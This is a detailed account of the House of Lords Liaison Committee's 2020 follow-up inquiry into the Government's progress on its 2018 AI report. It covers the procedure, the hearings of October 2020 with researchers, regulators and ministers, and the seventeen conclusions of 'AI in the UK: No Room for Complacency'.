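# The House of Lords follow-up inquiry on artificial intelligence, 2020: how "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" was made

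## Why the Lords returned to their 2018 report on AI, and under what rule

In autumn 2020 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, returned to a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that one of its committees had published in April 2018. The Lords Liaison Committee spent one morning, 14 October, asking researchers, regulators and ministers what the Government had done about the report. It published its findings on 18 December as *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The inquiry was the first use of a new procedure for following up the work of committees that no longer exist, according to WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020), a reprint of Parliament's press notice.

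The House of Lords Liaison Committee advises the House on the resources that select committees need, divides those resources among them, reviews their work and considers proposals for new committees. It does not normally investigate government policy. Its *Review of House of Lords investigative and scrutiny committee activity in 2019–20* (2020) lists eleven members in July 2020. Lord McFall of Alcluith, the Senior Deputy Speaker, chaired the committee from September 2016 to April 2021. The House of Commons has a separate committee of the same name, which played no part in these events.

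### Committees that end with their reports

A select committee is a cross-party group of members who take evidence on a subject and report to the House, and the Government must then reply in writing. Many Lords committees continue from one session of Parliament to the next, but a special inquiry committee is appointed to study one subject and ceases to exist once it has reported. Appointing at least one each session became the norm in 1993, according to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), and since a review in 2013 the House has appointed four, at least one of which examines how an existing Act is working. Peers suggest the subjects, and the Liaison Committee decides which to put to the House.

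The weakness of the arrangement shows after a committee publishes its report. Lord Lipsey, who had chaired a committee on opinion polling, described it in a debate on 3 October 2019, recorded in Hansard as *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). The clerks leave, the press office moves on to other work, and a chair who wants to hold ministers to the recommendations has to do it without help. The House does debate such reports, but Lipsey thought little of these debates, in which committee members mostly praised the chairman and one another.

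Baroness Tyler of Enfield had sat on five special inquiry committees and chaired one, on financial exclusion. For 18 months after it reported, she pressed the Government to act, and she believed that ministers and the financial regulator had acted as a result. Follow-up was therefore possible under the old arrangements, but it depended on one person's energy, and she felt she had "no status or backing from the House". Lord Shutt of Greetland, another former chair, spoke in similar terms at a 2018 evidence session (House of Lords, 2018). His committee had wanted a special unit in government to look after public inquiries, but the Government had refused. Auditors later found that the Home Office had such a unit for itself.

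### The AI Committee and its 2018 report

The House appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee) on 29 June 2017 to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired its 13 members, who worked for about nine months with a staff of three and two specialist advisers. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), records 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses heard in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, the BBC, and Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge, held a round table with technology firms, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. McFall later put the notional cost of any Lords committee inquiry at £225,000.

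The 2018 report, published on 16 April of that year, set aside superintelligent machines and a world without work as distractions from more ordinary and more pressing matters. Its recommendations ranged widely:

- On data, the AI Committee wanted a review of how far large technology companies were monopolising it, and a voice for individuals in "data trusts", a proposed arrangement under which organisations would share data on agreed terms.
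- On people and business, it asked for a growth fund for small AI firms, more visas for skilled workers, and government spending on retraining.
- On law, it opposed any general AI regulation for the time being and preferred to rely on existing regulators, but it asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to examine who is liable when an AI system causes harm.
- On ethics, it proposed five principles as the basis of a cross-sector code, and a global summit in London by the end of 2019.
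- On government itself, it wanted the new Office for AI, a unit that two departments shared, to write a national policy framework, with clear responsibility for it at the Cabinet table.

Clement-Jones spoke of 74 recommendations, and people still use that figure, but the list mixes requests with observations. In one entry the committee welcomes the Government's enthusiasm for AI, and in another it acknowledges that open data has limits. Nobody can mark such entries as done or not done, which makes later progress against the whole list harder to measure.

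The UK Government replied quickly, and its *AI in the UK* (2018) is dated 28 June 2018. In their covering letter, the ministers responsible, Gyimah and James (2018), called the report timely and well-informed and explained that their focus was "on policy development at this stage". The detailed answers, in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) from BEIS, then the business department, are similarly provisional. The Government agreed that existing regulators should take the lead and said it would engage the Law Commission "as appropriate". The Ministry of Defence refused to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the AI Committee had found to be different from those most other governments used. Instead of answering on the London summit, the Government described its AI Sector Deal, worth up to £0.95 billion in public, industrial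 and academic support.

The exchange over Recommendation 70 bears directly on what happened in 2020. The AI Committee had asked the Government to report to Parliament every year on progress against the 2018 report and its own AI policies. BEIS answered that reporting would follow the existing arrangements for the Industrial Strategy, which might need updating as new bodies were set up. This did not commit the Government to report to Parliament. The committee had foreseen that someone would need to keep track and had tried to give the Government that task, but by the time BEIS answered, it no longer had the standing to insist.

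Its former members could still speak in the Chamber. Opening a debate on the report on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones called the Government's reply "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). He credited ministers with accepting the case for an ethical approach and with setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new advisory body. He found the education department defensive about skills shortages and the defence ministry's position on autonomous weapons deeply worrying, and he doubted whether the Sector Deal amounted to a national policy. Several of his questions concerned bodies that had barely begun work, so only a later check could answer them. He asked whether the CDEI would have enough resources and when the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, would be running.

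### The review of July 2019 and the follow-up power

The means for such a check came out of a much larger reform. The Liaison Committee began reviewing the Lords committee system in January 2018, while the AI Committee was still at work, and published its *Review of House of Lords Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* on 17 July 2019. Brexit was a large part of the motive, since much of the House's committee work was organised around scrutiny of the European Union. Connolly (2022), in *A history of select committee scrutiny in the House of Lords*, judges that Brexit had made major reform more or less inevitable. The main proposal was to arrange committees by theme so that no large area of policy went unexamined, beginning with a new committee on public services. Follow-up of special inquiries was a minor part of the review.

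McFall explained that item to the House on 3 October 2019. The review had heard two complaints about special inquiry committees: that backbench members had too little say in choosing the subjects, and that there was little capacity for follow-up once a committee had disbanded. To meet the second, the Liaison Committee proposed the following procedure:

1. At a convenient point after publication, the chair of the former committee may formally ask the Liaison Committee to follow up the recommendations.
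2. The Liaison Committee decides, case by case, whether to agree.
3. If it agrees, it co-opts the former chair and three other former members, and holds a small number of evidence sessions.
4. It publishes a short report, to which the Government must respond in the usual way.

The rule lets former members of a committee use their expertise again without re-establishing the committee. For a few sessions they regain clerks, witnesses and a formal platform, which is most of what Tyler and Lipsey had missed, and they obtain a second written reply from the Government. A follow-up happens only if the former chair asks and the Liaison Committee consents. It has no timetable and can cover at most a sample of the original subject. The Government has a duty to reply, but its reply may not be useful. Lord Lang of Monkton, a member of the Liaison Committee, recalled in the same debate that the Government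 had taken about a year to answer one report from the Constitution Committee, which he then chaired, and two years to answer another, and that the answers were mostly bland.

Lipsey welcomed the idea of further hearings but wanted more, particularly continued staff support for former chairs who were promoting their reports. McFall offered no new money. He reminded members that the review had worked within a fixed budget, and that the Lords spent about £4 million a year on committee staff, compared with £16 million in the Commons. A follow-up of a few sessions suited that limited budget. The House then agreed to the review and all its recommendations without a vote.

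### Two letters and the opening of the inquiry

Less than four months later, on 30 January 2020, McFall wrote to the science minister about the 2018 report. His letter, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the Minister of State* (2020), appeared on 27 February. The House's agreed procedure did not require such a letter, but it was an easy way to check progress before calling witnesses.

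Amanda Solloway, by then the science minister, signed the reply on 14 August, and Parliament published it on 16 September. Solloway (2020) listed each of McFall's questions with an answer below it. The nearly forty questions, many in several parts, were grouped under the headings of the 2018 report's seven policy chapters. In most of them McFall asked for facts, such as how far data trusts had got, how many apprenticeships employers had funded by transferring their training levy, whether the ministerial group on future regulation still existed, and how the AI Council's work was being assessed. None concerned the Law Commission or legal liability.

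The Government answered fully where it had a programme to describe. It had funded three pilot data trusts in early 2019, and the lawyers on the project had concluded that trust law was the wrong legal form for them. Transfers of the apprenticeship levy had produced 910 starts in the 2018/19 academic year. A master's programme with industry had created more than 70 places, and conversion courses for 2,500 students were to start that autumn.

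The Government's answers about results were weaker. It said it was "too early" to assess the CDEI. The AI Council had held one formal and one informal meeting, and its working groups had stopped in the spring while it helped with the response to COVID-19. Asked again about a global summit, the Government pointed to London Tech Week, an annual industry event, and to the international AI principles it had signed. It would not change its definition of autonomous weapons. McFall had also asked how progress on a £200 million programme to train AI researchers would be reported to Parliament. The Government replied that the funding body, UK Research and Innovation, could supply information on request but did not routinely report on individual programmes. Parliament therefore still had to request this information two years after recommendation 70.

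The exchange took almost seven months from publication to publication. Solloway attributed the delay to "extraordinary times" and the need for contributions from teams across Government. The first reason almost certainly referred to the pandemic, though she did not name it in that sentence, and the second would have caused delay in any year. Some of the answers were out of date by the time she replied. One announced a guide for health service buyers of AI for "early July", in a letter dated mid-August. Another counted the AI Council's meetings only up to December 2019, while a third mentioned a further meeting in March 2020. It looks as though officials drafted the answers at different times and nobody updated them all. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows the weakness of scrutiny by letter, because the Liaison Committee could not point it out, or press a vague answer, without writing again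 and waiting for another reply.

The House of Lords Liaison Committee announced the hearing in *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), calling it the first follow-up session under the new procedure but giving no reason for beginning with AI. The rule left it to the former chair to request a session, so Clement-Jones presumably did. The committee may have been receptive, since Lang had told the House in October 2019 that the AI Committee was a fine example of what such a committee could do for public understanding. The notice named Clement-Jones and four other former members, one more than the review had provided for.

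The inquiry formally began on 30 September 2020, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the official record. That was two weeks after the minister's reply became public and two weeks before the witnesses appeared. The record also lists the two letters among the inquiry's papers.

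## The hearings of 14 October 2020

The Liaison Committee met by video on Wednesday 14 October 2020, in private at 9.15 and in public from 9.30. Three panels of three witnesses appeared at 9.30, 10.15 and 11.00, for about 45 minutes each. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) lists seven committee members as present: McFall, who chaired, Baronesses Hayter of Kentish Town and Walmsley, Earl Howe, and Lords Bradley, Low of Dalston and Tyler. Five former members of the AI Committee joined them for the oral evidence only: Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Hollick, the Bishop of Oxford, Baroness Rock and Lord St John of Bletso.

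Former members of the AI Committee asked the questions, although the review of July 2019 had described a follow-up by the Liaison Committee with a few former members added. McFall opened each session with a short welcome and handed over to Clement-Jones. The transcripts number 20 questions, but three of these are McFall's introductions. Clement-Jones and his four colleagues asked the rest, and the other six Liaison Committee members did not speak.

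Witnesses could prepare for most of the questions. Two days before the hearings, a notice on the pages of the former House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence listed fourteen likely questions, and members asked most of them in much the same words. They had planned to ask the first panel to rate the Government's approach to AI, but Rock softened the question, asking for one thing the Government could do to improve it, and the panel gave no ratings. Clement-Jones also understood that the ministers had agreed in advance which of them would answer which questions. Several of the morning's most informative replies answered follow-up questions that the notice had not listed.

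### The forecasts of 2017 revisited

The first panel was Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton; Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford who also directed the AI programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI; and Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist. Hall and Wooldridge had given evidence to the earlier inquiry in 2017. Clement-Jones repeated a question from that inquiry, about the biggest opportunities and risks of the next five years, so that the committee could compare the answers.

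Wooldridge stood by his predictions, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for the session. He still saw healthcare as the best opportunity, but warned that moving a technique from the laboratory to a hospital takes time to do properly. His main worry was data. Current AI methods need personal information to work for a person, so companies have a reason to collect it even if they never sell it. He also feared complacency, because AI systems are brittle and can perform well, then fail unexpectedly. When a program seems to diagnose cancers correctly, its users trust it and stop checking. He saw the same danger in a Durham system for judging whether police should hold people in custody overnight. He wanted AI to be "another voice in the room", with a human making the judgment.

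Susskind explained why such checking had become harder. Thirty or forty years earlier, AI systems often followed explicit rules taken from human experts, and a user could trace the reason for a diagnosis or a parole decision, but modern systems are far more opaque. He also said that companies do not necessarily hire the best computer scientists for their moral sensitivity, so engineers need practical guidance. Hall agreed, and thought a promise to use AI for good meant little in practice. She proposed simple audits of algorithms and data for bias, which could become new work for accountants, actuaries and lawyers.

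On research and training, the witnesses reported some progress since 2017, when Hall and Wooldridge had told the AI Committee that the UK trained too few people. Wooldridge said the new centres for doctoral training were having an effect, but there was still a long way to go. Hall said foreign students were still arriving, even from China, but universities did not have enough teachers for the courses. On Brexit, Hall saw a chance to end the fee gap between doctoral students from the European Union and those from elsewhere. Wooldridge, who recruits researchers able to work anywhere in the world, said the country's reputation for openness had "taken a bit of a battering".

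Just before the session ended, Clement-Jones asked a question that was not on the list, requesting one-word answers on whether the UK was as internationally competitive in AI as it had been during the AI Committee's inquiry. Susskind and Wooldridge said no, and Hall said yes. Clement-Jones promised to "unpack that at a future date" and closed the session before anyone gave a reason. Wooldridge's remarks about reputation suggest what he had in mind, but Susskind had said little on the subject beyond criticising what schools taught about AI. The question also did not specify how to measure competitiveness. Hall had already mentioned an index that placed the UK third, behind the United States and China, but a country can stay third while falling further behind the top two. The answers show that three well-informed people disagreed, but they do not support any firm finding about the UK's position.

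### From ethical principles to regulation

The second panel was Simon McDougall, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator; Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society; and Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for this session records broad agreement that the debate over principles was largely over. Kind said that organisations had published 100 ethical codes since 2017, but that these were hard to apply because a word such as fairness has several meanings. She gave the example of that summer's A-level results, when an algorithm had determined many pupils' grades after the pandemic stopped the exams. Taylor said that bias also has many definitions and that an algorithm will always fail some measure of it,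 so an organisation has to choose a measure and be open about the choice. Taylor also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator responsible for the A-level algorithm, but nobody asked him about it.

The three disagreed more over the law. Clement-Jones asked McDougall whether the ICO needed a wider remit that explicitly covered AI. McDougall thought not, because most of the hard cases involved personal data and so already came under data protection law, which has rules on automated decisions and on assessing risks in advance. He expected AI failures to resemble cybersecurity breaches, which mostly come from basic errors such as unpatched servers. Taylor saw a gap in the law on social media, but thought the bigger problem was that organisations did not know how to apply existing law to AI. He also said some regulators still lacked the skills they needed.

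Kind did not want a rush to legislate either, but she saw more problems with existing regulation. She cited a recent Court of Appeal ruling that the legal framework for facial recognition was insufficient. She also said that self-regulation had failed to keep up with online platforms, and that members of the public had repeatedly told her institute's researchers that their trust depended on outside oversight. She proposed leaving research free but requiring some form of quality check before anyone used a system on the public at large. Her facial recognition example is awkward for McDougall's position, because a picture of an identifiable face is personal data, so data protection law already applied when the court found the framework insufficient.

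St John asked whether the many public bodies concerned with AI worked well together. McDougall answered "so far, so good", and Taylor said they all talked to one another regularly, though both were part of the arrangements they were judging. Clement-Jones pressed them on the Regulatory Horizons Council, a new body that advised on rules for emerging technologies in every industry. Taylor acknowledged that its work clearly overlapped with the CDEI's and said the two bodies were trying to manage this. Kind, who spoke from outside government, said central government had adopted principles and standards, but local councils lacked the resources and guidance to put them into practice. Taylor agreed that practice varied a good deal.

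Hollick then asked how far the Government had met the aims for AI in its 2017 industrial strategy. Taylor reported good progress but thought most of the work lay ahead. Kind was more critical. She said ministers had talked much more a year earlier about leading the world in the safe and ethical use of AI, and that a distinctive British and European path no longer seemed to be a priority. This was her impression of the Government's tone, and she allowed that changed circumstances might explain it. She also said that Canadian public bodies had a duty to assess the impact of an algorithm before buying or using it, whereas British ones had guidance.

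### The ministers' evidence

Amanda Solloway, the science minister, and Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), appeared last. Lorna Gratton, a DCMS official and co-head of the Office for AI, joined them in place of a colleague who was ill. Clement-Jones asked whether the Government was where it wanted to be on AI, and what its priorities were for the next one, three and five years. Solloway listed commitments, including 16 new centres for doctoral training, 1,000 new PhDs over five years and £50 million for research fellowships. She also named several plans still to come and said "there are lots of strategies", but she did not say which priorities belonged to which period.

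Hollick asked whether the country needed a framework for ethical AI and, if so, whether it should have legal force. Dinenage answered that existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now", citing data protection law and the duty on public bodies to consider equality in their decisions (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). A few minutes earlier she had told the Bishop that legislation on online harms would be ready early in 2021, so she presumably meant that AI needed no general law of its own. Clement-Jones then asked which unregulated areas might be early candidates for regulation. Gratton had no specific thoughts and said that each sector's regulator was best placed to decide. Within the previous hour or so, Taylor and Kind had both named social media as a gap, and Kind had also named facial recognition.

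Rock wanted specific examples of AI in government. Solloway described one in detail, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which oversees the garages that carry out MOT tests (compulsory annual vehicle inspections). In 2019 the agency took three months of test data and used a clustering model (one that groups cases with similar patterns) to compare how garages behaved. It combined the results with each garage's disciplinary record to produce a risk score, and ranked garages to find possible fraud. The example is clear and useful, but one enforcement tool is little evidence of how widely departments used AI.

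On local government, Gratton called Kind's evidence "slightly disappointing" and promised to look into it. She pointed out that councils could buy AI through a new government marketplace. Clement-Jones then asked whether central departments needed stronger mechanisms to make them comply with the Government's data ethics framework and procurement guidelines. Dinenage had relied on the framework when members asked about ethics, but Gratton, the official responsible for it, replied that the framework and guidelines were both fairly new and that the level of compliance remained to be seen.

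Rock also asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI. Dinenage argued against it, drawing on her experience in six departments. She said that if one minister in one department is responsible for everything, the other departments may disengage, when all of them need to feel responsible for AI. As a health minister, she had inherited a strategy for carers written only from the health department's point of view. She brought in the other departments, and seven ministers eventually signed it. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister that he had yet heard. Her example can also support having a single minister, because the strategy improved when one minister took charge of involving the others.

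The session ended with a discussion of the UK's place in the world. Dinenage cited £10.1 billion of investment in British technology companies in 2019 and the country's large number of "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. These figures covered technology as a whole, so they could not settle the first panel's unresolved disagreement over AI. Nobody asked the ministers about autonomous weapons or legal liability, two subjects of the 2018 report, and no witness from the Ministry of Defence appeared.

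### What witnesses said about COVID-19

The pandemic was the largest change since 2018, and it came up in every session. Susskind said that early in 2020 governments had given technology companies huge discretion to collect smartphone records, bank statements and camera footage to trace the virus. He thought the moment had required it, but he wanted that discretion, and states' new emergency powers, reined in once the crisis eased. He was troubled that public debate about privacy had become less intense. Hollick later asked the ministers how they would maintain public trust when the pandemic response needed so much personal information. Dinenage talked about free online courses and public understanding of AI, and neither minister said when or how the emergency arrangements would end.

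Kind and McDougall were more reassuring about the UK. Kind's institute had held a round table with the Royal Society on sharing data during the pandemic. Participants complained of missing data, incompatible systems and a lack of political will, but did not generally see privacy rules as the obstacle. Researchers had struggled most to get data from private companies, for instance on the spread of misinformation. Kind therefore rejected the idea of choosing between privacy and the public good, and thought both should be weighed against private gain. Taylor accepted part of this but said some trade-off would always remain, and that people cared more about public benefit than about privacy. Both referred to research on public opinion without giving figures.

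Hollick's question about jobs produced the sharpest disagreement of the morning. He recalled that in 2017 the AI Committee had heard estimates that 10% to 50% of jobs were at risk. Susskind believed the pandemic had increased the threat, for two reasons. First, recessions tend to speed up automation. In the United States, about 88% of the losses in middle-skilled jobs over recent decades had come within a year of a recession. Second, machines do not fall ill or have to isolate, which gave employers a new incentive to replace people. He worried most about low-paid workers whose jobs involve manual skill or personal contact, because the same qualities that had protected them from automation now exposed them to the virus.

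Hall doubted that firms could act on the incentive, because many had no money to invest and some were "not even digital". She thought earlier forecasts had expected job losses to come too quickly, and that the pandemic had both sped up automation and slowed it down. Wooldridge expected AI mostly to change the nature of work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had suggested there was no point training more radiologists, but Wooldridge did not believe any had since lost a job to AI. He did expect job losses in work made up of quick, simple decisions, and was pessimistic about call centres.

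Much of this dispute is about timing, since a firm may want to automate but be unable to afford it until the economy recovers. The evidence from October 2020 could not settle it. Susskind noted that the state had at one point been paying up to 80% of the wages of 9.4 million workers. This support hid what employers might have done without it. His American figure shows when jobs disappeared but is weaker evidence of why, and he conceded that the pattern did not hold as well elsewhere.

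Hollick also asked McDougall how the Government could use AI to manage the pandemic. McDougall replied that he had not seen much use of AI in the first six months. The virus was new, so there was little data to train machine learning systems on, and people in a crisis fall back on methods they trust. He thought this might change over the following six months. McDougall led the ICO's work on COVID-19, so he was well placed to know about projects that used personal data, such as contact tracing and lists of people told to shield at home, but less likely to see laboratory research. This may explain why his answer differed from that of Hall, who had said less than two hours earlier that people had used AI in health during the crisis, both successfully and unsuccessfully. No member asked either of them about the difference.

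### Declared interests

The House of Lords Liaison Committee published *Declarations of interest for the artificial intelligence follow-up inquiry* (2020) on the evening before the hearing, and members also declared interests as they spoke. Clement-Jones was a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper and to the Council of Europe's committee on AI. Hollick was a director of the manufacturer Honeywell and chaired the advisory board of a publicly funded AI project at the University of Bath. St John said he had no direct interests.

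The questioners and witnesses had other connections. Rock and the Bishop of Oxford both sat on the board of the CDEI, whose chair, Taylor, was giving evidence. The Bishop was also working on a project with the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose director, Kind, was another witness. He told Taylor and Kind that he had worked closely with them both. Hall chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, was a member of the AI Council, and had co-written a review of the AI industry whose proposals the Government had partly funded. When Rock asked for one improvement, Hall asked ministers to strengthen the Office for AI and listen to the AI Council. She was the only witness to say that the UK was as competitive as before.

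These ties were useful in such a short hearing. The questioners already knew the institutions, so Clement-Jones could go straight to the overlap between two advisory bodies or to compliance with a particular framework. Despite these ties, witnesses still criticised the Government. Kind did so repeatedly, and Hall said the country was "nowhere near ready" on skills.

Clement-Jones had raised doubts about the CDEI's resources in 2018, yet on 14 October nobody asked Taylor or the ministers how well the body was performing. Two of the five questioners would have been inquiring into their own work, which made the subject harder to examine. Lack of time may be the whole explanation, but any of the Liaison Committee members who stayed silent could have asked. The witnesses also did not include companies that build AI, trade unions or people affected by automated decisions. Hall said the 2018 report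 had had "a huge impact", but she and the others who praised it worked in the same small field as its authors, so their praise is weak evidence of what it changed.

### Written evidence

Unlike the AI Committee's original inquiry, the follow-up probably took no written submissions, though the surviving records are not conclusive. A stored copy of the House of Lords Liaison Committee's inquiry page states that neither written evidence nor oral transcripts have been published, but UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcripts* lists three transcripts, all dated 21 October 2020. Another index, UK Parliament's *Publication types*, lists two letters, one declaration of interests, one report and one government response, but no written evidence. However, it appears to omit written evidence for other inquiries too.

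According to the notice of 12 October, the committee would base its report on what it gathered in the three sessions. The notice did not invite submissions. The exchange of letters with Solloway earlier in the year partly served as written evidence, but only for the Government's side. At the hearing she offered three times to share a grid showing which parts of government were responsible for AI, but the House of Lords Liaison Committee's list of the inquiry's publications includes no such document.

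## From the hearings to the report of 18 December 2020

### Who wrote the report

According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript, McFall said at the end of the hearings that Clement-Jones and his members would draft a report, which the Liaison Committee would then agree and publish. McFall called the drafters "the AI Committee", although that committee had ceased to exist in 2018. The members who had questioned the witnesses therefore also decided what to conclude from the evidence. The Liaison Committee was formally responsible for the report, though most of its members had sat through the morning without speaking.

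The former members again had staff to help them. McFall thanked the committee staff and "Philippa", who was almost certainly Dr F. P. Tudor, who sent out the Liaison Committee's agendas. A second follow-up, on political polling, ran alongside the AI inquiry. Lord Lipsey later praised the polling inquiry's clerk, Michael Collon, in *The Politics of Polling (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (Hansard, 2022). Lipsey had complained in 2019 that the clerks leave once a committee has reported, so the new procedure gave him some of what he wanted.

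Tudor also circulated written evidence that two witnesses, Wooldridge and Hall, sent after the hearings, though the House of Lords Liaison Committee's inquiry page shows none. Wooldridge's was among the papers with the committee's *Agenda* (2020) of 28 October, and Hall's came with its *Agenda* (2020) of 20 November, under "any other business". Parliament did not publish either paper, so outsiders cannot tell what the witnesses added or whether the drafters used it. Both witnesses had appeared on the first panel, and Hall sat on the AI Council, whose advice the committee would urge ministers to follow.

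The Liaison Committee probably agreed the text on 7 December. The draft cannot have been complete before 19 November, because it discusses a defence centre that the Government announced that day. Hall's evidence went to members for their meeting of 26 November. *Liaison Committee (Lords)*, UK Parliament's list of the committee's papers, records only one later meeting before publication, on 7 December. Members could instead have approved the text on 26 November or by correspondence.

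AI was a small part of the House of Lords Liaison Committee's work that autumn. According to a committee decisions document, members were choosing subjects for new special inquiries on 12 November. The agenda for 26 November covered gaps in scrutiny, international agreements and the Lords committee on COVID-19. Between 15 and 21 December the committee published four reports, including one on polling. The AI report appeared 65 days after the hearings, whereas the original AI Committee had worked for about nine months.

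### Seventeen conclusions

The 2020 report has two main chapters, "Living with artificial intelligence" and "Leading on artificial intelligence". The first covers the public, ethics, jobs and regulation, and the second covers the organisation of government, defence and the UK's international position. Each topic has several paragraphs of discussion followed by numbered conclusions. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints 17 of these conclusions and answers them.

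| Subject | Discussion (paragraphs) | Conclusions (paragraphs) | Main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public understanding and data | 8–18 | 19–21 | Explain to people how AI uses their data; speed up work on data trusts |
| Ethics | 22–31 | 32–34 | National standards from the CDEI for developing and using AI |
| Jobs | 35–44 | 45–46 | Identify the industries most at risk; train people to work alongside AI |
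| Public trust and regulation | 47–59 | 60–61 | No cross-cutting regulation for now; an ICO training course for regulators |
| Role of Government | 62–70 | 71–73 | A Cabinet Committee and a five-year AI strategy |
| Chief Data Officer | 74–78 | 79 | Appoint one immediately |
| Autonomy Development Centre | 80–82 | 83 | Align the UK's definition of autonomous weapons with its partners' |
| The UK as a world leader | 84–94 | 95–96 | Immigration rules that help study and research |

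Like the 2018 list, this one mixes requests with observations. In paragraph 71 the committee commends the Government for its range of advisory bodies, and in paragraph 95 it calls the UK an attractive place to develop AI. Of the requests, only the one for a training course includes a date. The committee addressed several requests to the CDEI, the AI Council and the ICO, although the House's procedure requires a reply only from the Government.

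The committee set out to examine progress since 2018, but none of its 17 conclusions states whether the Government had carried out a particular recommendation from that year. The conclusions also do not mention the annual progress report that the Government had avoided promising Parliament, or legal liability for harm caused by AI systems. The committee mostly used the hearings to write new recommendations.

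### Skills for regulators and the case against a general AI law

In paragraph 60 the committee concluded that cross-cutting regulation could not currently deal with the challenges of AI. Its wording is close to the Government's evidence. Gratton had told members that individual sectors were "best placed to identify the regulation needed", and the committee wrote that sector regulators were "better placed to identify gaps in regulation". Her evidence may not have changed anyone's mind, since the AI Committee had already opposed a general AI law in 2018. Taylor and McDougall also thought existing law could cover most cases.

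Kind's evidence fits this conclusion less well. She had named facial recognition as a gap in the law and wanted a quality check on systems used on the public, but neither point is among the 17 conclusions. According to Stevens & Bolton's *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*, a law firm's summary, the report does mention facial recognition elsewhere, citing some police forces' use of it as an example of how the use of AI had grown since 2018. The court ruling that Kind cited had also made facial recognition a legal problem.

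The committee preferred to wait because users and policymakers did not yet understand the risks well enough, and the word "currently" allows for a general law later. Relying on sector regulators is also difficult because a problem such as social media may fall outside the remit of every existing regulator. The Government was already preparing separate legislation on online harms.

Paragraph 61 follows from Taylor's remark that some regulators lacked the skills they needed. The committee wanted the ICO to develop a training course for other regulators' staff, with help from the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute. The course had to be ready and in use by July 2021, which gave the ICO about seven months, and the Office for AI would monitor how many regulators took it up. Choosing the ICO made some sense, since McDougall had told members that most of the hard cases involved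 personal data.

The committee relied on sector regulators to find the gaps in the law, but it also asked for a course to teach them to evaluate the risks. Some regulators might not recognise the gaps until they had the training. The committee could have asked the CDEI or the Office for AI to report on gaps in the meantime, but it gave both bodies only a supporting role.

### Coordination, a Cabinet Committee and a strategy

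The best-supported proposal was for better coordination. Members had heard evidence for it from the ministers themselves. Solloway told them that she had asked for a grid of responsibilities "because I was not quite sure where everything sat". Dinenage said the resulting document looked quite complicated, but she considered the spread of responsibility a strength, provided that departments worked together. Kind's evidence about local councils and Taylor's admission that the work of two advisory bodies overlapped both counted against her view.

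The committee agreed with the critics and, in paragraph 72, called for a Cabinet Committee, a standing group of senior ministers, to oversee the direction of AI policy and the use of data by national and local government. No minister or official had suggested one, but the idea has a precedent in the 2018 report's call for clear responsibility at the Cabinet table. Dinenage had objected that other departments would lose interest if there were a single AI minister. A Cabinet Committee avoids that objection because it brings several departments together. The committee did not ask for a single minister in any of its 17 conclusions.

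The Cabinet Committee's first task would be to commission and approve a five-year strategy. Solloway's answer to Clement-Jones's question about priorities is good evidence that the Government had no single ranked plan, or at least that the science minister could not describe one. It is weaker evidence that another strategy would help. Solloway had said the AI Council's road map was awaiting publication, so the Lords committee was asking for a strategy when the Government's main expert advisers had already drafted proposals for the next steps.

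The strategy would also cover whether the existing advisory bodies and their remits were sufficient. This addressed Taylor's point about overlap without criticising any of the bodies by name. In paragraphs 33 and 34 the committee asked one of them, the CDEI, to do more by leading national and international discussion of how to put ethics into practice, and by publishing national standards in two parts, one for developing AI and one for using it. The request fits the evidence that organisations had plenty of ethical codes but found them hard to apply. However, two of the five former members sat on the CDEI's board.

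### Data trusts and public opinion

Hall's influence is clearest in paragraph 21. She had told members that data trusts were the first recommendation of the AI industry review she wrote with Jérôme Pesenti, and she had asked ministers to listen to the AI Council. The committee told the Government to make sure it was listening to the Council, and to develop and deploy data trusts "as envisaged in the Hall-Pesenti Review". By then the Government had reported that the lawyers on its pilot projects considered trust law the wrong legal form, and Dinenage had said that the Open Data Institute, a research organisation, was continuing the work. The committee may have had a looser arrangement in mind, but none of its three conclusions on data mentions the lawyers' finding.

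The committee also wrote that the public understood the use of data better than the Government gave them credit for. This looks like a reply to Dinenage, who had said there seemed to be "no rhyme or reason" to which uses of AI people accepted. Kind and Taylor had both referred to research on public attitudes, so the committee had some basis for disagreeing with her, but neither had given figures. Susskind had asked that governments take back the discretion they had granted to technology companies in the pandemic, but the committee did not recommend this. Paragraph 19 mentions only that COVID-19 had highlighted the opportunities and risks of using data.

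### Jobs and complacency

The witnesses had disagreed most about jobs, and the committee reasonably concluded that there was "no clear sense" of the effect AI would have on them. It asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked, and it wanted a training scheme for people who would work alongside AI, both of which make sense whichever forecast is right.

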